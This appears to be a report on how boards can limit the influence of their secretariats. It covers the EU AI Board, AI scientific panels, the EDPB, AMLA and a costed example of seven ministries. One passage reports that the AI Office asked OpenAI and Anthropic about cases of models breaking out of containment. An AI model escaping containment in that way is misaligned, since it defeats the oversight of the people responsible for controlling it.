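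The AI Board endorsed new rules in November 2026, twenty months after the proposal. According to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), members will elect a chair for two years, and the rules will apply from the next meeting, expected in March 2027. Disagreement among members seems to have delayed the change more than any resistance from staff.

An elected chair could reduce the AI Office's advantage in experience. Cyprus and Ireland each chaired only two meetings. At the Board's pace so far, ten meetings in 26 months, a chair serving two years would lead about nine. But the rotating chair came from the government that held the presidency of the Council, which has a large team working on EU business. An elected chair from a small ministry might have to ask the Office for help more often. The effect of an elected chair may depend on whether the chair's government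 pays for one or two assistants.

Neither the March 2025 minutes nor the Commission's summaries of the seventh and tenth meetings identify a passage that staff changed because a member objected, but such changes may have gone unrecorded. The Office drafts the minutes under the chair's responsibility, and members agreed in March 2025 that a member who wants their position recorded must ask during the meeting. Members could also have raised most objections earlier, in a sub-group or a telephone call.

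No published study appears to measure secretariat dominance on the AI Board or on any of the AI panels described below. A researcher could start by requesting drafts and governments' written comments under the EU's access-to-documents rules, which cover the Board's papers. If staff usually rejected comments from several governments without explaining why, and the members still approved the text, their approval would be weaker evidence that they controlled its content. Confidentiality rules would probably block access to the most interesting papers on frontier companies.

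### The scientists who can warn the AI Office

The Commission appointed the AI Act's scientific panel in June 2026, after an open call for up to 60 experts. Its members serve in a personal capacity and must be independent of AI companies. Governments influence the panel's size and geographical balance but do not appoint their own representatives to it.

The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a reasoned warning to the Office that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or should fall under the stricter rules for models with systemic risk. The panel can issue one without the Office's permission. The Office must inform the Board before the Commission uses its powers to investigate the alert, so the Board can learn of a problem that the Office might not have chosen to raise. But the Commission doesn't have to investigate, and if the Office did nothing, Board members would depend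 on the panel or the Office to tell them.

The panel influenced the Office's work in its first months. After a special meeting with Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on 9 October, panel members supplied questions for the Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked the companies about every case of a model breaking out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and how their safety practices had changed.

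This is more direct influence than the Board's published records show, but it passes through the Office. If the panel suggested 30 questions and the Office sent 10, it would be true that the panel contributed, even if the other 20 were the ones the Office or the companies found most awkward. The Office may equally have used every question. Publishing the panel's list alongside the final requests, perhaps after the investigation ends, would show which questions were used.

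The Office also influences what the panel works on. At the November meeting, it explained which of its priorities needed scientific advice, and panel members could suggest other topics to discuss with it. It makes sense for scientists to work on questions that the enforcer needs answered, but this may leave them no time to look for risks that the Office has missed. An alert that the Office didn't want would be the best evidence of the panel's independence. A lack of alerts would be harder to interpret, since there might be nothing to warn about.

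### Two international groups of experts

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set the terms of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Secretary-General runs an open call and proposes 40 members, no more than two of whom may share a nationality or affiliation. The Assembly then appoints them to serve in a personal capacity for three years. UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 applications for the first panel. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

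Governments therefore had the final vote, but only on the complete list. A country that disliked three of the 40 names had to accept them or vote against a panel it otherwise wanted. EFSA's board has more choice, because it selects scientists from a list with twice as many names as posts. There is also a good reason to vote on a complete list, because if every government could replace a name, the panel might lose its balance of regions and subjects, and the strongest governments might remove their critics.

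UN staff provide the secretariat for the UN's AI panel. The panel's experts write an annual report that should be relevant to policy without recommending particular policies, and they present it to a Global Dialogue of governments. The report doesn't cover military uses of AI. It also doesn't need the line-by-line approval that governments give to summaries from the UN's climate science panel. Staff could still affect the report by choosing which studies to summarise for the 40 part-time members.

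The International AI Safety Report began with a UK summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated people to an advisory panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025. The panel commented on drafts, but the independent experts who wrote the report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had full discretion over its content. The UK's AI Security Institute houses the secretariat.

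Unlike the Brandenburg ministries that checked the demography report, a nominee can't veto a passage and can only tell the writers that it is wrong or unfair. The Safety Report can include findings that are inconvenient for a government, partly because it doesn't oblige any government to act on them.

| | AI Act's scientific panel | UN panel | Safety Report's advisory panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects members | Commission, after an open call | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | Governments and international organisations nominate |
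| Whom members speak for | Themselves | Themselves | Nominated by a government or organisation, but without a veto |
| Secretariat | AI Office | UN staff | UK AI Security Institute |
| Who controls the text | Panel for its own alerts, AI Office for requests to companies | Panel members | Chair and writers |
| What can follow | Commission may investigate a model | Governments discuss the report | Governments may use the report |

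Serving in a personal capacity protects experts from instructions, but it doesn't determine who reads the material first or writes the first draft. The Safety Report's secretariat belongs to an institute that tests frontier models, so the report may have to assess research by its own host. The chair, Bengio, also has a research programme. In September 2026, Canada's AI minister pointed to a $150 million investment in his work on safer AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Most people qualified to lead such a report will have research to fund, so excluding everyone with an interest would exclude much of the expertise. It's more practical to disclose these interests and let the nominees publish disagreements.

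### Proposals for an international board

The Hugging Face attack and other incidents strengthened calls for an international AI body. In September 2026, Canada and 19 other countries issued a statement at the UN calling on member states to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The same day, US President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI.

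The 20 governments described what the institution might do but did not say who would sit on its board. Its tasks still suggest where staff would have influence. The secretariat, or a laboratory it hires, will probably run the tests that determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. If governments meet only after a test finds that it has, the staff who run the test effectively control when the board meets. Members could reduce this dependence by letting any small group of governments call a meeting or order a second test.

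Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wants to create a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). It would evaluate AI models before their release and check that they do what they're supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. He did not specify the board's seats, votes or staff in his September announcement.

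The Financial Stability Board (FSB) would be an unusual model for a board with equal seats. It coordinates financial regulation among major economies and gives the largest of them three seats each, while other countries have one or two. It decides by consensus, so the extra seats mainly let a country send officials from its finance ministry, central bank and market regulator. Its recommendations have no legal force. Its small secretariat works from the Bank for International Settlements in Basel.

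An AI board with the same structure could include both the ministry that wants an AI industry and the agency that worries about its risks. Countries without a large AI industry might object, since they would face many of the same dangers with fewer seats. If the board decided by consensus, these countries could block a decision, but so could the United States or any other country where a frontier company is based.

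The FSB also doesn't approve banks' products one by one, whereas Solomon wants an AI body to test models before release. This would require more technical staff and much faster decisions. If the body's board met every 13 weeks and had to approve each test result, a model whose tests finished at a random time would wait six and a half weeks on average for the next meeting. The board would probably delegate these decisions to an executive committee or to the staff. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, real authority would move to the secretariat because the decisions were urgent, however the seats were distributed.

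In 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a small AI office within the UN Secretariat that would report to the Secretary-General. Such an office could start quickly, without a treaty or a new board. But governments would influence it mainly through the Secretary-General and the UN budget, and could not instruct it directly as a board might. The advisory body also considered a full international AI agency but did not recommend creating one at that stage.

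By December 2026 the Canadian proposal had gained more support but still had no confirmed structure. The open letter to EU leaders endorsed it, and the EU was pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. In Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026), Solomon said the need had become more urgent but did not directly answer whether governments had agreed to create the board.

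In the meantime, Canada set up a national AI advisory council. Prime Minister Mark Carney chose researchers, executives, investors and public-sector leaders as its members (Kervin, 2026, *Carney names new council to advise Ottawa on AI*). BNN Bloomberg's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role' in new AI advisory council* (2026) reports that he will "play an active role" in setting its agenda. His involvement makes it more likely that the advice will reach someone who can use it, and less likely that staff alone will choose the subjects. But it also lets the person receiving the advice decide which questions the council considers. If members can publish unsolicited advice, they will have some protection against a prime minister who wants to avoid a subject.

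## Design rules that limit a secretariat's control

A secretariat can control a board because its staff set the agenda, write the papers, hold the information and often keep their jobs whatever the members think of them. Rules can limit each of these sources of control. But hardly anyone has compared boards that adopted a rule with similar boards that didn't, so the evidence is mostly members' opinions, single cases and laboratory experiments.

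### Rules on the agenda

The least demanding rule lets members add agenda items. Malan and Dimauro found that members of EU agency boards can ask the chair before a meeting to add or delete an item, and that the board usually adopts the agenda when it meets. The AI Board's new rules of procedure likewise began with a proposal from one representative. This shows that a member can initiate a change, but not that staff would otherwise have prevented it.

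Members should be able to submit their own papers as well as propose agenda items, because proposing an item gives them less influence if the secretariat then writes the paper. This makes meetings more crowded, so some boards require several members to support an item. A fixed number of supporters is a stricter requirement on a small board, since three members are 11 per cent of the AI Board but 43 per cent of a seven-member board.

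An executive committee gives a few members time to examine business before it reaches the others. The EU's workplace safety agency has a board of about 85 and an executive board of eight, which meets at least three times a year and can take some urgent decisions provisionally. Malan and Dimauro's research suggests that this makes the full board more efficient, because some members have already negotiated the decisions. This also means that more than 70 members see a proposal only after it has been negotiated.

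PMNCH's *Governance Paper* (2005), which a consultant wrote for a partnership on the health of mothers and children, recommends an executive committee of seven with a quorum of five. The chair, two co-chairs and a representative of the host body, the World Health Organization, would be members automatically. If the committee decided by simple majority with five people present, the chair and co-chairs could pass a decision on their own. The consultant warned that a few partners might control decisions and the rest might lose interest, but thought that choosing members carefully would reduce both risks.

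An executive committee can even make it easier for the secretariat to control decisions, because it then has to persuade seven people instead of forty. On the EU boards that Font studied, the Commission settled much of the business in small preparatory meetings. Members outside the committee would have some protection if they could attend its meetings, read its notes and take turns serving on it. The consultant also proposed that the full board ratify emergency decisions at its next meeting, which helps only if those decisions can still be reversed by then.

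The third agenda rule is that the chair should not come from the host body. The migration fund's chair heads the organisation that employs the secretariat, whereas members of the European Data Protection Board elect their chair. No study compares the two arrangements. An independent chair's own organisation must provide a good deal of staff time, and a chair who can't spare the time may leave the agenda to the secretariat anyway.

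### Rules on the papers

Many boards could require papers to set out alternatives, but staff can easily comply without giving members a real choice. Suppose the seven ministries, whose ideal budgets run from 15 to 60 million euros, face a secretariat that wants 70 million. It could offer them 5, 70 and 90. All seven prefer 70 to 90, and four prefer 70 to 5, so 70 wins and looks like the moderate option. If any member can name an option for staff to cost, one of them can propose 40, which beats 70.

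A member should therefore propose the alternative. This takes staff time, and some of the alternatives will be frivolous. The case for this rule rests mainly on the formal models, and Eavey's experiments with rival bureaus suggest that it won't always work.

Amendment rights work similarly but apply later, once members have the text. In the formal example, they cut the budget from 70 to 40. They are less useful for a long technical document, because an amendment that one ministry drafts during the meeting may contradict another part of the document. One respondent to Malan and Dimauro's survey wanted to send written remarks while staff were still drafting, which would give the secretariat time to fix such contradictions, but also to talk the member out of the change.

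Most boards already have deadlines for papers, so the main question is what happens when staff miss one. A strict rule would postpone a late paper to the next meeting unless most members agreed to consider it. On a board that meets quarterly, one late paper could then delay a programme by three months. Staff could also submit a paper late to postpone a proposal they disliked, so members need the power to waive the rule. Members' complaints about late papers are good evidence of the problem, but nobody has tested this remedy.

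Recording dissent lets outsiders and later members see that somebody objected and why. Woodall's dissents on the US Financial Stability Oversight Council are the best example, although he lost both votes. Recording dissent may also make members less flexible. Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton found that negotiators were less flexible when their constituents could watch them. A board can reduce this problem by keeping the discussion private and letting members write a short dissent after the vote.

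Minutes could also record what the secretariat recommended before members commented. After two years, members could check how many of their decisions differed from the recommendations and whether the differences were substantial. The only drawbacks would be slightly longer minutes and some embarrassment.

### Rules on information

The US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, partly to avoid depending on the president's budget office for figures. In 1994 the CBO estimated that President Clinton's health plan would increase the deficit in its first years, although the administration expected a reduction. Members of Congress therefore had a second estimate from analysts who did not work for the plan's sponsors, and board staff serve the same purpose.

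Congress can afford more than 200 analysts and support staff, but a small board can't. The earlier joint-analyst calculation suggests that even one person may be worth hiring if every ministry has to contribute, though it uses assumed numbers.

Board staff can become a second secretariat. If an analyst condenses 600 pages into ten and members read only the ten, the analyst decides what information reaches them. The board's staff and the secretariat may also start to negotiate with each other and bring the board an agreed text, which would leave members with no more control than before and more staff to pay. To limit these risks, a board could let its analyst criticise papers but not draft decisions, send every analysis to all members at the same time, and appoint the analyst for a fixed term.

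Members with direct access to data can check some facts without an analyst. The UN office that administers the migration fund's money publishes each fund's contributions and payments online, so members can see what has been spent without relying on the secretariat. This costs members almost nothing, but payments don't show whether a project worked. Access also has to be a right, or managers can refuse to share their files, as CGIAR's directors general did.

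An inspector can examine what board members don't have time to. The Global Fund's Inspector General was willing to criticise the board, but the board's leaders could delay the report. A fixed publication date would prevent such delays. The main cost is the inspector's office, which only a large programme can justify. A smaller programme can hire an outside evaluator every few years, as long as the board, not the secretariat, writes the questions and receives the report first.

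### Rules on careers

Staff are likely to pay attention to whoever can end their contracts. Font's interviews are fairly good evidence of this, although the Commission held most of the power over directors' contracts in that study. A board that wants a loyal secretariat should therefore control the appointment, assessment and dismissal of the secretariat's head.

Busuioc examined how boards used their powers over directors and found that formal control isn't enough. The board of the EU's chemicals agency assigns some of this work to subgroups. According to Malan and Dimauro, one subgroup acts as the executive director's reporting officers, who appraise the director's performance, and another prepares the selection of a new director. This gives a few members a clear duty that a board of more than 30 might neglect. Malan and Dimauro don't test whether the arrangement changed anything.

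The director may start to please only the members who write the appraisal, so the board should rotate who writes it. If members mark the director down for recommendations they dislike, staff will learn to keep unwelcome ideas to themselves, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. It would be safer to judge the director on whether papers arrived on time, disclosed the main risks and included the options members had asked for.

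### A secretariat that the host employs but cannot instruct

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) helps national authorities apply the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consistently. The EDPB's *The European Data Protection Board* lists the board's members as the heads of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who checks how EU bodies handle personal data. The EDPS is also the host body, so one member employs the staff who serve the whole board.

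The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is a member of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and also hosts its secretariat. Article 75 of the GDPR is meant to stop the EDPS from controlling the secretariat. The secretariat's staff must work exclusively under the instructions of the Board's chair, and their reporting lines must be separate from those of other EDPS staff. Under the EDPB and EDPS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2018), the secretariat also has its own email addresses and its own offices, which other EDPS staff can enter only with permission, and it marks official documents as the Board's.

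The memorandum divides the remaining powers as follows.

| Power | Host body (EDPS) | Board |
|---|---|---|
| Daily work | None | Chair gives the instructions |
| Recruitment | Hires the staff | Chair helps define the jobs and organise the selection |
| Appraisal and promotion | Applies its own staff rules | Can give an opinion |
| Budget | Prepares and defends it | Chair works with the host on it, and the host consults the Board |
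| Individual payments | Checks and signs, and can refuse | Head of the secretariat decides in practice |

If the host departs from the Board's opinion on staffing or the budget, it must first seek consensus and then explain its reasons. The Board learns about the disagreement but can't overrule the host. The memorandum also describes the head of the secretariat as host staff and gives the chair no veto over that person's appointment or promotion. Article 75 therefore regulates who instructs the secretariat's staff much more strongly than who controls their careers.

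It also does little to protect the other members from the secretariat. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the secretariat led the drafting of 21 opinions in 2025 and contributed to eight more. The secretariat also organised over 500 meetings, about two for every working day. The chair, Anu Talus, also heads Finland's data protection authority and can't follow all of this. Members depend on her, or on their own officials in the expert groups, to notice if staff are steering a text.

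The Board does leave one decision about information to its elected officers. When somebody requests access to the Board's documents, a deputy chair signs the first reply and the chair signs the answer to any appeal. Staff prepare these replies but can't refuse a request on their own.

Another weakness is that the EDPB's budget is part of its host's. It accounted for about a third of the total in 2024, according to figures in the European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* (2026). In 2022 the host supported the Board by twice asking for more staff and money for both bodies, but the European Commission refused. In the EDPB's *Lack of resources puts enforcement of individuals’ data protection rights at risk* (2022), Andrea Jelinek, then the chair, called the secretariat understaffed.

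The EDPB's budget, which paid for meetings, translation and IT as well as salaries, grew from €7.67 million in 2023 to €8.82 million in 2025. The 47 staff counted for 2025 include people in the host's administration who support the Board. Isabelle Vereecken, who heads the secretariat, still thought staffing fell short of its needs, though she welcomed an increase for 2026. Jelinek had made the same complaint from the members' side, which gives it more weight because heads of secretariats usually want more staff.

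No published study seems to test whether Article 75 keeps the secretariat independent of its host. The best test would be a dispute in which the EDPS disagreed with most national authorities, because a researcher could then check whose arguments appeared in the secretariat's first draft. Agreement between the Board and the EDPS is less informative. When the Board intervened in a court case in support of the EDPS in 2025, for example, both may simply have read the law in the same way.

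The EU could apply the same rule to the AI Board, whose secretariat, the AI Office, belongs to the Commission. The staff who prepare the Board's meetings would then take instructions only from its elected chair. This would require little more than a change in the law and a few separate posts. But members would still be unable to see a company's test results, so the Office would keep its most important advantage over them.

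### National supervisors and full-time members at AMLA

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1620* (2024) created the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) with two boards. The General Board is made up of national supervisors and the units that analyse reports of suspicious transactions. The Executive Board consists of AMLA's chair and five other full-time members. The executive director, who manages the staff, attends Executive Board meetings without a vote, according to *Article 63 Composition and appointment of the Executive Board* (2024), Springlex's copy of part of the law. A Commission representative can join the debate on certain tasks and has access only to the documents for those tasks.

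Full-time members solve the most obvious problem with a part-time board, which is that its members lack time for long files. Suppose each of the General Board's 54 members spends two days a month on AMLA, and each of the six Executive Board members spends 20. The totals are similar, at 108 and 120 days a month. But the General Board's members will mostly spend their two days reading the same papers, while each Executive Board member has time for a file that takes a week.

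The drawback is that full-time members may come to resemble a secretariat with votes, because they work beside the staff, know the files and see each other daily. If they and the staff agree before the national supervisors meet, the supervisors are at the same disadvantage as members of an ordinary board, except that the people with the information now also have formal authority.

National supervisors have some say in choosing these members. According to the Council of the EU's *Appointment of the five full-time Executive Board members* (2025), the Commission draws up a shortlist, the General Board proposes names from it, the European Parliament approves them and the Council of national ministers appoints them for four-year terms. Each body can block a candidate, but only the Commission can add one to the shortlist. A member who wanted another EU post afterwards would therefore have a reason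 to stay on good terms with the Commission.

The Executive Board adopted its own rules of procedure in June 2025 (AMLA, 2025). AML Intelligence's *AMLA's five-member senior leadership team voted in* reported that some national delegations on the larger General Board were already questioning the need for monthly meetings because of the workload. Meeting less often would save General Board members time, but it would probably give the Executive Board's full-time members more influence.

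It is too early to judge the results, because AMLA is not due to supervise selected financial institutions directly until 2028. Its General Board would look effective if it sometimes changed a draft that the full-time members and the staff both supported. If it never did, a researcher would need to check whether the full-time members had consulted national supervisors beforehand.

### Preparatory groups and a secretariat for the board

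Malan and Dimauro recommended that the boards of EU agencies in general use working groups more, and consider preparatory groups that screen information and prepare documents for the full meeting. They also recommended that agencies without a board secretariat consider creating one to give members the right amount of information to make decisions.

Their evidence for the groups is mainly that members like them. They reported that over 40 per cent of respondents saw scope for better use of subgroups, but this appears to be the share who rated subgroups' efficiency below the top mark. Only 10 per cent gave one of the two lowest marks. The survey therefore shows mild dissatisfaction at most, and it can't show whether boards with preparatory groups make better decisions.

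Malan and Dimauro treat the board secretariat as part of the agency's support for the board and expect the agency to staff it. The secretariat would probably help with late and overlong papers, but its staff would still work for the organisation that the board oversees. To count as board staff, they would need to answer to the chair, and members would need a say in their appointment.

Malan and Dimauro also suggested that boards decide routine matters in writing, to free meetings for strategy. This is sensible if any member can move an item to a meeting and silence counts as abstention rather than agreement. The drawback is that staff must chase members for replies.

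Malan and Dimauro think boards should also survey their members. The EU's intellectual property office already does this every year, but the board's secretariat runs the survey, so members give their opinion of the papers to people who help prepare them. A board member could collect the answers instead. It would also help to ask which options members had wanted to see but didn't, since a general question about satisfaction won't reveal them.

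### A board of seven with a small budget

Suppose seven ministries share a programme that costs €10 million a year. Each has one vote, they meet four times a year, and one of them hosts the secretariat. They are willing to spend €50,000 a year on controlling the secretariat, including their officials' time, valued at €500 a day. The costs below are assumptions.

| Rule, from cheapest to dearest | Cost per year | What it rests on |
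|---|---|---|
| Any two members can add an item and submit a paper | About €0 | Reasoning and one example |
| A late paper waits unless five members agree to take it | About €0 | Reasoning |
| Minutes record dissent and the secretariat's first recommendation | €1,000 | Reasoning and one example |
| Members meet without staff for an hour before each meeting | €1,750 | Reasoning |
| Three members appraise the head of the secretariat | €3,000 | Evidence from interviews |
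| Members can name one option per meeting for staff to cost | €6,000 | A formal model, with mixed laboratory evidence |
| Two named members check the main paper for two days each | €8,000 | Reasoning, with indirect evidence from experiments |
| The chair comes from a ministry that is not the host | €10,000 | Reasoning |
| An outside evaluator reports to the board every three years | €15,000 | Evidence that evaluators find faults, but not that members gain control |
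| An analyst works for the board one day a week | €22,000 | A formal model |

The first nine rules cost €44,750, about 0.45 per cent of the programme's budget, so the board can afford all of them except the analyst. The rules will pay for themselves if they prevent slightly more than €44,750 of waste.

Naming two readers reduces free-riding at a modest cost. Nobody has to volunteer, and everyone knows whom to blame if an obvious mistake gets through. A two-day read won't match the €15,000 check in the earlier model, but it should catch more mistakes than seven quick reads. The murder mystery experiment suggests that it helps if everyone knows who the expert is, so the board should choose readers for their knowledge of the subject rather than simply rotating them.

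If the papers are too technical for any ministry to check, the board could drop the readers and the evaluation and hire the analyst instead, for a total cost of €43,750. The analyst would see every paper, whereas the evaluator would look back only once every three years. But without the evaluation, the board would have no outside check on the analyst.

The host ministry should not supply the chair or take part in the appraisal. As the employer, it will have to sign the contract of the secretariat's head, so the ministries should agree in advance that it will follow the panel's assessment unless employment law prevents this. The data protection memorandum has a weaker rule, which requires the host only to give reasons.

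The list does not include an executive committee because a board of seven can already hold a proper discussion. The governance paper for the health partnership cites reviews that recommend boards of fewer than 15. A committee of three would leave the other four ministries with less to do and less reason to read the papers. The board might reconsider if it grew to 20 members or had to make decisions between meetings.

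If the board could adopt only three rules, the appraisal, the named readers and the member's option would probably limit the secretariat's control the most. The appraisal gives the secretariat a reason to serve the members, naming readers makes somebody read the paper, and the member's option prevents staff from choosing all the options. Letting members add agenda items is easier, but it helps only those who already know what the secretariat has left out.

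Several rules would change if the seven members were experts serving in a personal capacity. The board would have to pay them for reading, because they have no ministry that would gain from any savings. Papers could arrive later, since nobody would need to consult a minister. Recorded dissent would matter more, because experts have no money or staff to withhold. The experts could still appraise the secretariat's head, but the bodies that fund the programme would have to promise to act on the result. Those bodies, not the secretariat, should also choose the experts, preferably for a single long term.
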